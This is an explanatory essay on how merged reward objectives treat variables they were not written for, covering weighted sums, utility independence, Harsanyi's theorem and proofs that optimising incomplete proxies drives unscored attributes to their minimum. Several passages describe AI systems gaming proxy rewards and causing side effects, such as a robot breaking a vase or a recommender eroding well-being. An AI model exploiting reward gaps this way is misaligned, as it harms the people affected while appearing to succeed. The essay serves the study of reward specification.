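# How merged objectives should treat variables they were not written for

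## Why merged objectives must value things they were never written for

Designers often give an AI system several objectives and merge them into a single score for the system to maximise. Each objective covers only some features of the world, but every plan changes other features too. The merged score has to treat those other features in some way, even if nobody decided how, and by default it usually gives them no weight. Decision theorists, logicians and machine-learning researchers have worked out several alternatives, which sometimes lead to different plans.

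### Objectives, variables and weighted sums

A variable is any feature of an outcome that can take more than one value, such as how long a trip lasts, how clean a floor is, or whether a vase is in one piece. An objective, in everyday use, is a wish about some of those features. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) defines an objective as something a decision maker wants to achieve by making a decision. Its example objectives for a summer holiday are to see a new part of the country, get outdoors and not spend too much.

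A machine needs its objective expressed in numbers. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) shows how to do this for a car. "Minimise time" becomes the trip's duration in seconds, "minimise cost" its price in dollars, and "minimise collisions" the peak acceleration or jerk. The last measure is a proxy, since a car can brake hard without hitting anything. The objective is then a function that takes the values of some variables and returns a score, with higher scores for better outcomes.

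A utility function scores whole outcomes, whereas a reward function scores individual actions. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a reward function R(s, a) returns a number each time the system takes action a in state s, and the system learns to maximise the total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) quotes, holds that maximising such a total can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. Even if this is true, somebody still has to find a suitable reward. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the environment fixes the states, the actions and how one state leads to the next, while the designer has to craft the reward. So nothing in the environment will correct a reward that leaves something out.

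Few designers write the reward in one piece. Most reward functions contain several distinct elements, according to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024): a self-driving car should reach its destination while respecting traffic laws and avoiding obstacles. The simplest way to join such component objectives is a weighted sum. Multiply each component u_i by a weight w_i and add:

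$$U(x) = w_1 u_1(x) + w_2 u_2(x) + \dots + w_n u_n(x)$$

The weights act as exchange rates. If w₁ is twice w₂, one point gained on u₁ makes up for two points lost on u₂. Only the proportions matter, since doubling every weight doesn't change the ranking of outcomes.

*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) states that, in reinforcement learning, maximising a weighted sum of several reward totals is the same problem as maximising the total of one ordinary reward, the weighted sum of the rewards at each step. After the merger, the learner can therefore work from one number per step, with no record of which component covered what. The equivalence also requires every component to have a value in every state, which raises the question of where that value comes from in states the component's author never considered.

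### Why people write objectives separately

Sometimes the components have different authors. One member of Bond and colleagues' team helped a large high-tech firm specify its objectives from the individual views of 12 executives. In machine learning, the components can also come from different sources of evidence about what the same people want. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies how to merge two conflicting reward functions from different sources.

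Robot designers have another reason. A reward has to work in many places, the designer can test it in only a few, and a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one test environment often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment and then used statistical inference to find a common one. They tried this on grid worlds, with 30 participants and five environments, and on motion planning for a robot arm that had to move near a person and some fragile objects. Compared with writing one reward for all the environments at once, participants took 51.4% less time on average. The robot's regret in new environments, meaning its shortfall from the best achievable true reward, was 69.8% lower. (Some of that second gain may come from the inference step and not from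 the separate writing, a confound that Ratner and colleagues acknowledge and try to control for.)

The follow-up tests matter most for merging. Separate writing had its strongest advantage when each environment contained only a subset of the features relevant to the task. Otherwise it did about as well as joint writing. So separate writing helps most in the conditions that leave each component with the most variables it does not cover.

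Language model developers split objectives by dataset and by quality. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) trains one reward model, a network whose scores stand in for human judgement, on comparisons of helpfulness and another on comparisons of harmlessness. Some objectives are deliberately narrow. A scoring prompt in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) instructs a helpfulness scorer to ignore safety, politeness and tone, and to give a refusal at most 2 out of 10, because harmlessness is scored separately.

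### Three gaps

The scope of a component objective is the set of variables, and the range of their values, over which someone specified or trained it. A plan can go beyond that scope in three ways, some of which cause much more trouble than others.

An outside variable is one that lies beyond a given component's scope. The mildest case is one that another component covers. Safety, for example, is an outside variable for the helpfulness scorer, but the harmlessness score still gives it weight in the merged objective. Giving safety no weight in the helpfulness component even prevents double counting, provided the value of safety does not depend on how helpful the answer is. The remaining risk is mostly that the weights are wrong.

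An uncovered variable lies outside the scope of every component, so changing the components' weights cannot help. There is decent evidence that such variables are normal. Bond and colleagues asked MBA students to list the objectives that mattered in choosing a business school, a decision all of them had recently made. The students then ticked the relevant items on a master list of 28. Among the 62 who completed the task correctly, the average student had written down 7.4 objectives and ticked 13.6, of which 7.6 matched nothing on the student's own list. Students could tick a box with little thought, so their rankings are more convincing. 71% had failed to write down at least one of what they later ranked as their top five objectives, and 10% had left out the one they ranked first. The true gap is probably wider, because the master list came from the researchers' brainstorming and talks with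 earlier students, so the count excludes anything none of them thought of.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, think more care could not close the gap, and call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They compare rewards to contracts, which economists and legal scholars have long regarded as incomplete. People cannot think of every contingency, drafting takes effort, and a court cannot verify everything that matters. Reward designers face versions of all these limits, and sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to revise the reward later. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, for which specifying a reward that is right for every pair of input and output is infeasible in practice.

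Law and custom can fill gaps in a contract, but a weighted sum has no such institution behind it. Suppose an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 makes no exception for a hurricane that wipes out the crop. The parties never meant to require delivery in that case, and law and custom can supply the missing term. When a weighted sum is applied to a case it wasn't written for, arithmetic alone determines the value.

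The remaining gap arises when a covered variable takes a value nobody considered. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warn in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that strategies a robot learned while cleaning an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. "Clean" is a variable in both places, but the designers considered only the office. In *Toy model piece 4*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019) discusses a preference for n + 1 people over n people. A population of 10²⁰ makes sense in a star-spanning civilisation but not in an idyllic village, so the range over which the variable is meaningful depends on the rest of the world.

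It is not always clear whether something is an uncovered variable or an unconsidered value. Ratner and colleagues mention a self-driving car whose designer worked in clear weather and didn't plan for slowing down on a wet road. Wetness is an uncovered variable if the designer's list of variables had no entry for the road surface, and a new value of a covered variable if the list had an entry that always read "dry", but the car skids in both cases.

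### A dinner, a floor and a vase

A small example is enough to compare the ways of treating these gaps. A household robot has two objectives. Its cooking objective scores meal quality, m, from 0 to 10, and its cleaning objective scores floor cleanliness, f, from 0 to 10. Each has a weight of 1, so the merged objective is m + f. A vase stands on the floor, and neither objective has a term for it. The robot has three plans. It can do nothing, cook and then clean carefully around the vase, or cook and then clean fast, which gets the floor cleaner but breaks the vase.

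| Plan | Meal quality m | Floor cleanliness f | Vase | Sum m + f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 3 | intact | 3 |
| Careful | 7 | 7 | intact | 14 |
| Fast | 7 | 9 | broken | 16 |

All three gaps can arise in this household. The cooking objective doesn't cover floor cleanliness, but the cleaning objective does. Neither objective covers the vase. And if a pipe bursts and floods the kitchen, f must still assign a value to a kind of floor its designer never scored.

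Adding the cooking and cleaning objectives gives an intact vase a value of zero, even if the designer claims to have taken no position on the vase. To rank the plans, the robot needs a score for each full outcome, which includes the state of the vase. The cooking objective takes only m and the cleaning objective only f, so their sum gives every outcome the same score whether the vase is intact or broken. In symbols, with y for the variables a component covers and z for all the others, the sum replaces each component u(y) with its indifferent extension, U(y, z) = u(y). Fast then beats Careful by 16 to 14. If an intact vase were worth p points instead of zero, Careful would score 14 + p and would win whenever p was greater than 2.

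Amodei and colleagues describe the same effect for a single objective. If it focuses on one aspect of a large environment, it may "implicitly" express indifference over the rest, and an agent may then cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. Adding more components does not remove the problem, because each adds its reward regardless of the others. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training a language model by reinforcement learning, a linear reward gave the model points for grounding an answer in evidence whether or not the answer was correct. The robot likewise earns its floor points whether or not the vase breaks.

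This kind of indifference is sound when the list of variables is complete. Wolfgang Schwarz's decision theory textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a person who judges flats by size, location and rent. Two flats that match on all three, say 40 square metres, central and £500 a month, are by assumption equally good for that person. If someone forgot to list damp, the same formula would still give a damp flat and a dry one the same score whenever they matched on the three listed attributes.

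Armstrong once used this default deliberately. He extended each partial preference to all possible worlds, treated it as indifferent to whatever it left out, and took a weighted sum of the results. In *Toy model piece 5* he reports that the method fails. Each preference adds half a point to the preferred option, subtracts half a point from the other and gives zero to options it does not mention. An option B can then tie with A, despite losing their only direct comparison, because B also gains points from comparisons that leave A's score unchanged.

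The robot will still do something even if the designer forbids it to compare Careful with Fast. If it stands still, it has carried out Wait and given up 11 points relative to Careful to protect a vase that Careful would have protected too. If it tosses a coin between Careful and Fast, the vase breaks half the time. Each procedure determines how likely the vase is to break, so an agent that must act cannot go without a rule. This doesn't show that the robot values the vase at some particular number, and having no ranking between two outcomes is different from ranking them equal.

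Nor is it enough to add a term for the vase. Amodei and colleagues point out that there are many kinds of "vase": the robot could short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and a designer may not be able to list and penalise every such disruption. The rule therefore has to cover variables that nobody has named, and researchers have proposed or used at least six:

- Ignore the variable, as the plain sum does.
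- Rank nothing that differs in it, so that a preference compares two outcomes only when they share the same background, as in Armstrong's *Toy model piece 4*.
- Keep it as it was, by subtracting a penalty for changes to the environment, which Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate with an agent that should walk around a vase.
- Infer its value, by treating the written objective as evidence about a fuller one, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, do for a robot that meets lava its designer never considered.
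- Let a trained reward model extrapolate, and accept whatever score it gives to the unfamiliar outcome.
- Restrict each component to its own cases with a gate, a rule or learned function that decides when a component counts and with what weight, like the network that combines 19 separate scores according to the prompt in ArmoRM, one of the reward models that *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) evaluates.

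## Indifference: counting an unmentioned variable as worth nothing

The indifferent extension, U(y, z) = u(y), makes every value of z equally good. It also implies that z never changes how much y matters, so a clean floor is worth the same in an empty flat as in one full of crawling babies. Someone who writes u(y) may never have considered this second implication.

In a linear reward this amounts to a weight of zero. Shi and Knox write a reward as w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where the x's describe a trajectory, meaning a whole course of events. Put the missing variable on the list as xₙ₊₁ and ask which weight gives every trajectory the score it had before. Only wₙ₊₁ = 0 does, because with any other weight the score would move whenever xₙ₊₁ moved. (It is the slope that is zero. One could credit the household with 100 points for its vase, intact or broken, without altering a single ranking.)

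Fitting the other weights carefully won't reveal the omission. In Shi and Knox's method, a person chooses between pairs of invented trajectories, and each choice rules out some of the possible weights. But the method builds those trajectories from the listed features. If the vase isn't on the list, it won't appear in any of the pairs, and the person can make every choice perfectly and still end up with a robot that breaks it.

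### The case for zero

The arguments for this default are stronger than the vase example suggests. One is modularity. Bacchus and Grove (1995, online 2013) point out in *Graphical models for preference and utility* that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of variables, and in principle each outcome could need its own utility. If the household robot's designer scores meals and floors in whole points from 0 to 10 and the vase is either intact or broken, there are 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 outcomes. Ten more yes-or-no features raise that to 247,808. Scoring all these variables separately takes 44 numbers. It also lets the cooking author work without knowing about the cleaning objective, and revise the cooking score later without anyone else having to redo theirs.

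A zero also prevents double counting, as it does for safety in the helpfulness scorer. Suppose somebody adds a third objective that gives 5 points for an intact vase, and the cleaning author has put the same 5 points into the cleaning score. The robot will now give up 9 points of dinner to save a vase worth 5. Shi and Knox deliberately leave variables out for a related reason. They draw a diagram of which variables cause which, and allow a variable to be omitted if the reward already accounts for all of its direct causes. This protects only the variables on the diagram. Redundant and forgotten variables both end up without a term, so nobody can tell from the finished reward which omissions were deliberate.

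The last argument for indifference is that a designer who knows nothing about z has no more reason to reward an increase in it than to penalise one, so zero is the natural guess (in statistical terms, a prior centred on zero). This is reasonable for a sensor reading labelled "x17" but not for a vase, since almost anyone would guess that breaking it makes things worse. Even for x17, a designer whose best guess is zero may be unsure of it and might want the robot to ask before acting. The indifferent extension treats the guess as certain, which removes the robot's reason to ask.

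### When the sum is exactly right

Adding up indifferent extensions sometimes makes no error. This requires an additive decomposition, which Bacchus and Grove define. A function has an additive decomposition over some sets of variables if it is a sum of terms, each depending on the variables in only one of the sets. The sets may overlap.

Let V be the true utility, the one that includes everything people care about. Suppose that V is a sum of terms t₁, …, tₖ, that all the variables in each term lie within the scope of at least one component, and that the scopes together cover every variable that matters. Assign each term to exactly one component whose scope contains it, and let uᵢ be the sum of the terms assigned to component i. None of the terms in uᵢ depends on a variable outside that component's scope, so ignoring those variables changes nothing. Every term appears once in the total. Writing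 yᵢ for the variables in component i's scope, and x for the full outcome,

$$\sum_i u_i(y_i) = \sum_j t_j = V(x)$$

The merged objective then agrees with V on every outcome, and therefore on every gamble over outcomes. Conversely, if indifferent extensions add up to V, then V is a sum of terms that each lie within one scope, so no weaker condition on V would be enough.

The household fails this condition if V = m + f + 5v, where v is 1 for an intact vase and 0 for a broken one, because the term 5v is in nobody's scope.

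The words "exactly one component" matter too. Suppose both authors cover the time t at which the robot finishes, because diners dislike waiting and the household dislikes a wet floor in the evening, so that V = a(m, t) + b(t, f). The cooking author scores outcomes with the floor at its usual level f₀, and the cleaning author scores them with the meal at its usual level m₀. Adding the two scores gives

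$$V(m, t, f_0) + V(m_0, t, f) = V(m, t, f) + V(m_0, t, f_0)$$

The last term depends on t, so the merged objective counts time twice. Subtracting that term corrects the sum, but someone has to notice the overlap first.

Indifference can also give the right plan when some variables are uncovered. Economists have studied this as a problem of limited awareness. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) ask when a decision maker who considers only some propositions will make the choices that one who considers all of them would endorse. Let uᵣ be the utility of the consequences that the first decision maker considers and u_u the utility of the rest. If total utility is uᵣ + u_u, the best considered act is the one that maximises expected uᵣ. Grant and Quiggin also allow an interaction term k·uᵣ·u_u, provided that 1 + k·uᵣ and 1 + k·u_u stay positive and that the chance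 events in the two parts are independent.

Grant and Quiggin's model also assumes, through its notation, that unconsidered consequences depend only on unconsidered acts and events. The vase example violates this assumption, since cleaning fast is a considered act and it breaks the vase. The robot can therefore go wrong even if the household's values are perfectly additive, because one plan changes both the floor and the vase. Leaving the vase out would be harmless if no available plan could affect it.

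### When two variables interact

Decision analysts can test whether the true utility is a sum by asking a person to compare two gambles. Panchal's engineering lectures, *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, take this test from the standard textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. The test uses two values of one variable, y and y′, and two of another, z and z′. One gamble is a coin toss between (y, z) and (y′, z′), and the other is a coin toss between (y, z′) and (y′, z). Each value is equally likely in both gambles, which differ only in how the values are paired. If the person is indifferent between the gambles for all such values, the variables are additively independent, which is true if and only if the utility is a sum of a function of y and a function of z.

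Bacchus and Grove give an example in which adding separate scores for health and wealth fails. Being healthy and wealthy has a utility of 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. A coin toss between both and neither has an expected utility of 2.5, while a coin toss between health alone and wealth alone has 1.5. The two variables are complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is present. Suppose one author scores health in people who aren't wealthy (2 points) and another scores wealth in people who aren't healthy (1 point). Adding their scores gives 3 for having both, but the true utility is 5. The sum also ranks health alone for certain, at 2, above the coin toss between both and neither, at 1.5. The true utilities rank the coin toss higher, 2.5 to 2.

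This person still satisfies a weaker condition called utility independence. Whatever the person's wealth, gambles that offer a higher chance of health are better, and the same goes for wealth whatever the person's health. When this holds in both directions, Panchal's notes give the utility as

$$u(y,z) = k_Y u_Y(y) + k_Z u_Z(z) + k_{YZ} u_Y(y) u_Z(z)$$

With the top utility rescaled to 1, the health and wealth example has a weight of 0.4 on health, a weight of 0.2 on wealth, and an interaction of 0.4 between them. A plain sum cannot represent the interaction, even though it is as large as the weight on health.

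A weaker condition can be enough if the aim is only to rank sure outcomes, not gambles. A group of variables is preferentially independent of the others if the ranking of outcomes within the group stays the same whatever values the others are held at. The economist Gerard Debreu showed in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) that if preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, at least three variables matter, and every group of variables is preferentially independent of the rest, then some sum of one-variable scores ranks all the sure outcomes correctly. With only two variables, like meals and floors, preferential independence alone doesn't guarantee that such a sum exists.

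A sum that ranks every sure outcome correctly may still rank gambles incorrectly. For example, if u = yz and both variables lie between 1 and 10, the sum log y + log z ranks sure outcomes in the same order as u. But a coin toss between (1, 1) and (10, 10) has an expected utility of 50.5, while one between (1, 10) and (10, 1) has an expected utility of 10. The sum of logs gives both gambles the same expected score. A robot that is uncertain what its actions will lead to is always choosing between gambles, so it needs the stricter condition.

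Some interactions are bad enough to make even the ranking of sure outcomes wrong. Suppose the robot can serve a cold dinner or cook over a gas flame, and can wash the floor with water or with a flammable solvent. The flame improves the meal and the solvent improves the floor, but using both starts a fire that lowers the score by 20 points.

| | Water (f = 6) | Solvent (f = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Cold dinner (m = 5) | 11 | 13 |
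| Gas flame (m = 8) | 14 | 16 by the sum, −4 in truth |

Adding the scores ranks the worst outcome, the flame with the solvent, highest, and no reweighting or rescoring can fix this. With water on the floor, the flame is better than a cold dinner, so any additive score that ranks these correctly must give the flame more points. With a cold dinner, the solvent is better than water, so it must also get more points than water. The flame and the solvent together then get the highest total. This can happen even if both authors tested their own objectives thoroughly and got every number right.

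(One could describe the fire as a third variable that nobody listed. The true utility would then be additive again, m + f minus 20 for a fire, and the failure would be one of coverage. The kitchen burns down under either description.)

*Uncertainty from the small to the large* (2021), a paper in economic theory, starts from much the same problem in studying people. Researchers often observe related decisions in isolation, without directly measuring whether the prizes are complements. The paper's model uses a joint utility over pairs of prizes, one from each decision. To merge two objectives properly, a designer would need something like that joint utility, which two separately written scores do not contain.

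### Harsanyi's theorem and its list of outcomes

The standard argument for weighted sums is the aggregation theorem, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi wanted to know how society's preferences should depend on those of its members. Component objectives can take the place of the members because the theorem requires only the members' rankings.

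In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves gives conditions under which a sum of individuals' utilities, on suitably chosen scales, represents the overall ranking of lotteries over a finite set X of outcomes. Each individual's ranking of these lotteries and the overall ranking must obey the axioms of expected utility theory. The rankings must also satisfy a Pareto condition: if every individual finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, then A is at least as good overall, and it is strictly better overall if it is strictly better for at least one individual.

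Pareto indifference requires the overall ranking to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) state in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* that this condition alone forces the overall utility into the form θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ plus a constant, though some weights may be negative. They also state that extending the condition from indifference to "at least as good" rules out negative weights.

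By Pareto indifference, two lotteries with the same expected score on every component must have the same overall expected utility. Overall expected utility is therefore a function of the expected component scores. Mixing two lotteries with a coin toss averages both their expected scores and their overall expected utilities. A function that preserves averages in this way is linear, apart from a constant.

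The theorem does not supply the weights. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, describes them as almost arbitrary unless one first fixes the scale of each utility, because doubling a component's scores and halving its weight leaves the sum as it was. It also needs scores whose averages rank gambles correctly, which a designer's 0-to-10 rating of floors may not provide. (The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark object, similarly, that utilities derived from choices between gambles may not measure well-being. Greaves replies that before decision theory the word "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning for Harsanyi to get wrong.)

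For merged objectives, the most important premise is the set X. Greaves requires the outcomes in X to be "specific enough to pin down everything that matters" to anyone's well-being, and every individual's utility assigns a number to each outcome. The cooking objective assigns numbers only to meals. Before the theorem can apply, someone has to extend that objective to outcomes that include floors and vases, and the theorem does not specify how.

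If both objectives use the indifferent extension, the theorem makes matters worse by turning their omission into a requirement. For example, two outcomes might have the same meal and the same floor, but an intact vase in one and a broken vase in the other. The cooking and cleaning objectives are both indifferent between these outcomes, so by Pareto indifference the merged objective must be too. No merger that satisfies the theorem's conditions can therefore give the vase any weight.

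Rejecting the Pareto condition here seems better than accepting that result. Unanimous preferences among people deserve deference because people are supposed to know what is good for them. Even so, Greaves reports an objection from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that individuals are sovereign over their tastes, but their beliefs about facts deserve no such deference. Agreement between two objectives that have no term for the vase deserves even less deference on whether the vase matters. The alternative is to let the component objectives leave some outcomes unranked. Danan and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases by using sets of utility functions, but the merged ranking may then have gaps too.

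### Not caring about a variable, or averaging it out

A designer can care a good deal about the vase and still write a score that depends only on the floor. The score then stands for an average over what usually happens to the vase:

$$u(y) = E[\,U(y, z) \mid y\,]$$

This reading goes back to Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 book founded modern Bayesian decision theory. Savage called a simplified description of a decision a "small world" and the full description, with everything the person cares about, the "grand world". Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, illustrate the difference with a guaranteed prize of a million dollars. The prize is certain in the small world, but in the grand world the winner may still fall ill, face a lawsuit or lose the money in a crash, so the prize is a gamble over many possible lives. Under expected utility theory, the simplification doesn't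 change the answer as long as the utility of "a million dollars" equals the probability-weighted average of the utilities of those lives.

The probabilities in that average come from testing and may not hold for the planner. Suppose a broken vase lowers a run's value by 5 points, and that in testing a vase broke in 1% of the runs that ended with a clean floor. The designer rates each run as a whole and then fits a score to floor cleanliness alone. A floor at 9 then scores 9 − 0.01 × 5 = 8.95, which includes a deduction of only 0.05 for the vase. A planner that always cleans fast breaks the vase every time and loses the full 5 points, a hundred times that deduction. Under the merged objective the fast plan is worth 7 + 8.95 = 15.95, but its true value is 7 + 9 − 5 = 11, which is less than the 14 for the careful plan that never breaks the vase.

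The average would have been good enough for plans not too different from the ones in the test. If the fast plan broke the vase with probability q, its true value would be 16 − 5q, which beats 14 as long as q is below 40%. More generally, the true expected utility of a plan π is

$$\sum_y P(y \mid \pi)\; E[\,U(y,z) \mid y, \pi\,]$$

and the averaged score replaces the last factor with E[U(y, z) | y], measured in testing. The replacement is harmless if, once the state of the floor is known, the plan provides no further information about the vase. In the test runs, a floor at 9 meant a 1% chance of a broken vase. Under the fast plan it means certainty.

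Testing would hardly distinguish the designer who averages from the one who doesn't care, because they score the same floor 8.95 and 9, and most ratings are too noisy to show that gap. Once the robot starts breaking vases, the score from the designer who doesn't care is still correct, but the designer who averages needs a new average for every plan that changes the odds of a broken vase. Computing that average takes the full utility U(y, z), which the designer left out to keep the objective simple.

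Merging makes this harder because each component may include an average taken in a different place. The cleaning author may have tested in a house with a vase on the floor, and the cooking author in a house where it stood on a high shelf. Their scores then contain different beliefs about how often vases break, and the sum may not match any single set of probabilities. Danan and colleagues note that Harsanyi's result becomes an impossibility result when individuals have different subjective probabilities. Correlations between the parts also cause problems. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) finds that Savage's axioms support maximising expected utility within a small world only if the lotteries in different small worlds are probabilistically independent.

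A designer who wants the robot to be especially wary of bad outcomes can't average first and add the caution later. Thoma and Weisberg show this for risk-weighted expected utility, a rival theory that can give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst case. Their example is a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2, which the theory values at 5/9 under a risk-averse setting. If the two lower outcomes are first combined into one, valued at their own risk-weighted value of 1/4, the gamble's value falls to 4/9. Under such a rule, an option's value can therefore depend on which variables the designer averaged over beforehand.

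Savage did not think every simplification was acceptable. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world. On Binmore's account, the theory describes people who have already worked through what they would think in each situation that might arise and revised their judgements until they were consistent. People can finish doing this only in a small enough world. The designer's 1% comes from observed runs, but the planner can choose a plan that nobody has ever run.

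## What strong optimisation does to variables that no objective mentions

The household robot compared only three plans. A stronger planner compares millions, so it is more likely to find one that gains a little on the scored variables by giving up something nobody scored. Russell (2014), a computer scientist, warned in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He likened this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for but not what he wanted.

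Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, attribute the pressure on unmentioned variables to scarcity, because the resources those variables use could go to mentioned ones. A weight of zero doesn't explain the pressure by itself, since a robot that places no value on a vase has no reason to protect it or to break it.

### One budget for everything

Their model describes the world by L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), all of which people care about. True utility U(s) is continuous and increases in every attribute. The robot gets a proxy objective that increases in J of the attributes, where J < L, and does not depend on the rest, so it is an indifferent extension.

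A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and increases in every attribute, so more of any attribute uses up more of a shared budget. Each attribute i cannot fall below a floor, bᵢ. The robot moves the world gradually through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go. The route is not specified in the model.

By Theorem 1, if the robot's path settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to increase a mentioned attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not be final. The argument holds regardless of how much people value the unmentioned attribute or how the proxy weights the mentioned ones.

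Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the result isn't always bad, since some things may be worth giving up completely. Whether the robot does harm depends on what is gained in return.

### A recommender that improves and then gets worse

Their example is a system that recommends content. It has four attributes: ad revenue a, engagement quality b, content diversity c and community well-being d. Utility is a + b + c + d. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, which the model expresses as a² + b² + c² + d² ≤ 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers reward only a + b. (Squares grow again below zero, which would break the rule that C increases in every attribute, so the example needs a floor of zero under each one.)

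Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with plenty of diversity and well-being. It then raises a and b together while c and d fall together, using the whole budget throughout.

| State (a, b, c, d) | Reward a + b | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises over the first eight points of reward and falls back to its starting level over the next four. By then the system has collected 99% of the available reward, and collecting the last 1% lowers utility by nearly two more points. A weak optimiser might never get that far, so testing the recommender with one would make its objective look good. This fits a warning in *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy.

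### Losses without limit

The floors keep the recommender's losses small. For an example without floors, consider two attributes with utility a + b and the constraint eᵃ + eᵇ ≤ 2, where only a is rewarded. The best feasible state is (0, 0), with a utility of 0. From there the robot can raise a by lowering b, but a always stays below ln 2, about 0.693.

At b = −1, a is about 0.49 and utility is about −0.51. At b = −10, a is about 0.693 and utility is about −9.3. The robot therefore gains 0.2 points of reward while people lose 8.8 points of utility. Lowering b further to −20 would reduce utility by another 10 points and increase reward by about 0.00002, and an agent that only maximises a would still do it.

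Theorem 2 gives the general condition for losses like these. Ignoring the floors, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and have a utility of at least u must be compact (bounded and including its own edge) for every utility level u. This means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, every u and every unmentioned attribute, a low enough floor under that attribute guarantees that the robot ends up with a utility of u or less.

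The two-attribute case illustrates the proof. Among states with a utility of at least −1, the highest value of a is about 0.585, which the robot reaches at b ≈ −1.585. If b can fall any further, the robot can get a higher a, but every state with a higher a has a utility below −1. A robot that keeps improving its score therefore has to leave the acceptable set. Compactness guarantees that the acceptable set has a highest score.

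Proposition 1 gives conditions that are enough for compactness. They concern an attribute's sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

Compactness holds if U and C are both sums of one-attribute functions, each sensitivity never rises as its attribute grows and eventually tends to zero, and the budget cost of an extra unit never drops below some positive amount. The second requirement covers both diminishing returns and rising costs. (The two-attribute case fails the last requirement, because eᵇ flattens out as b falls, but it is compact anyway.)

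*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a case where compactness fails. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. The robot trades x for y one for one, and y is worth twice as much, so utility rises for as long as the robot continues. If the designer rewards x instead, utility along the constraint is 10 − x, which falls without limit as x grows. Without compactness, some incomplete proxies are harmless, but others may still be ruinous.

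### Merging helps only as far as it adds coverage

The proxy in these theorems can combine objectives written by any number of people. Suppose a designer adds up n components with positive weights, and each component is continuous and increases in every attribute within its scope. The sum is continuous, increases in every attribute that at least one component covers, and ignores all the others. Both theorems therefore apply to it as long as the components together leave out at least one attribute that people care about.

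Suppose a revenue team and an engagement team each write an objective for the recommender, and the two are merged as a + b. Optimising the merged objective lowers utility from 16 to 14.1. Weighting revenue three times as heavily as engagement lowers it to 12.6, and no positive weights do better than 14.1. Adding diversity as a third component, with equal weights, raises utility to 17.3, though well-being still ends at zero. Adding one missing attribute helped more here than any change to the weights could. But by Theorem 2, if the floors are low enough, omitting a single attribute is enough to cause a loss of any size.

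A more cautious merger doesn't change this. Suppose the robot maximises its worst component score instead of the sum. It can still lower an unmentioned attribute and spread the freed budget over all the mentioned ones, which raises every component score, including the worst. Neth argues more generally that doing well on a set of proxies doesn't solve the problem if they all miss a feature that nobody can measure.

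Once the scopes cover every attribute, Theorem 1 no longer applies to any of them, but strong optimisation can still do damage. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) extends the model to proxies that increase in every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. If the feasible attribute values are bounded, some such proxy leads a strong enough optimiser to a utility of η or less if and only if some state on the Pareto frontier has a utility that low. The frontier is the set of states where raising one attribute means lowering another. The state (10, 0, 0, 0) is on the recommender's frontier, so some objective that increases in all four attributes still drives utility down to 10.

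That objective may be contrived, and Cross and colleagues stress that they prove such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. But ordinary weights can have nearly the same effect as leaving an attribute out. If diversity and well-being each get a weight of 0.01 and the others a weight of 1, the system ends with a total utility of 14.3 and about 0.07 each of diversity and well-being. Well-being ends at 0 when the objective omits it.

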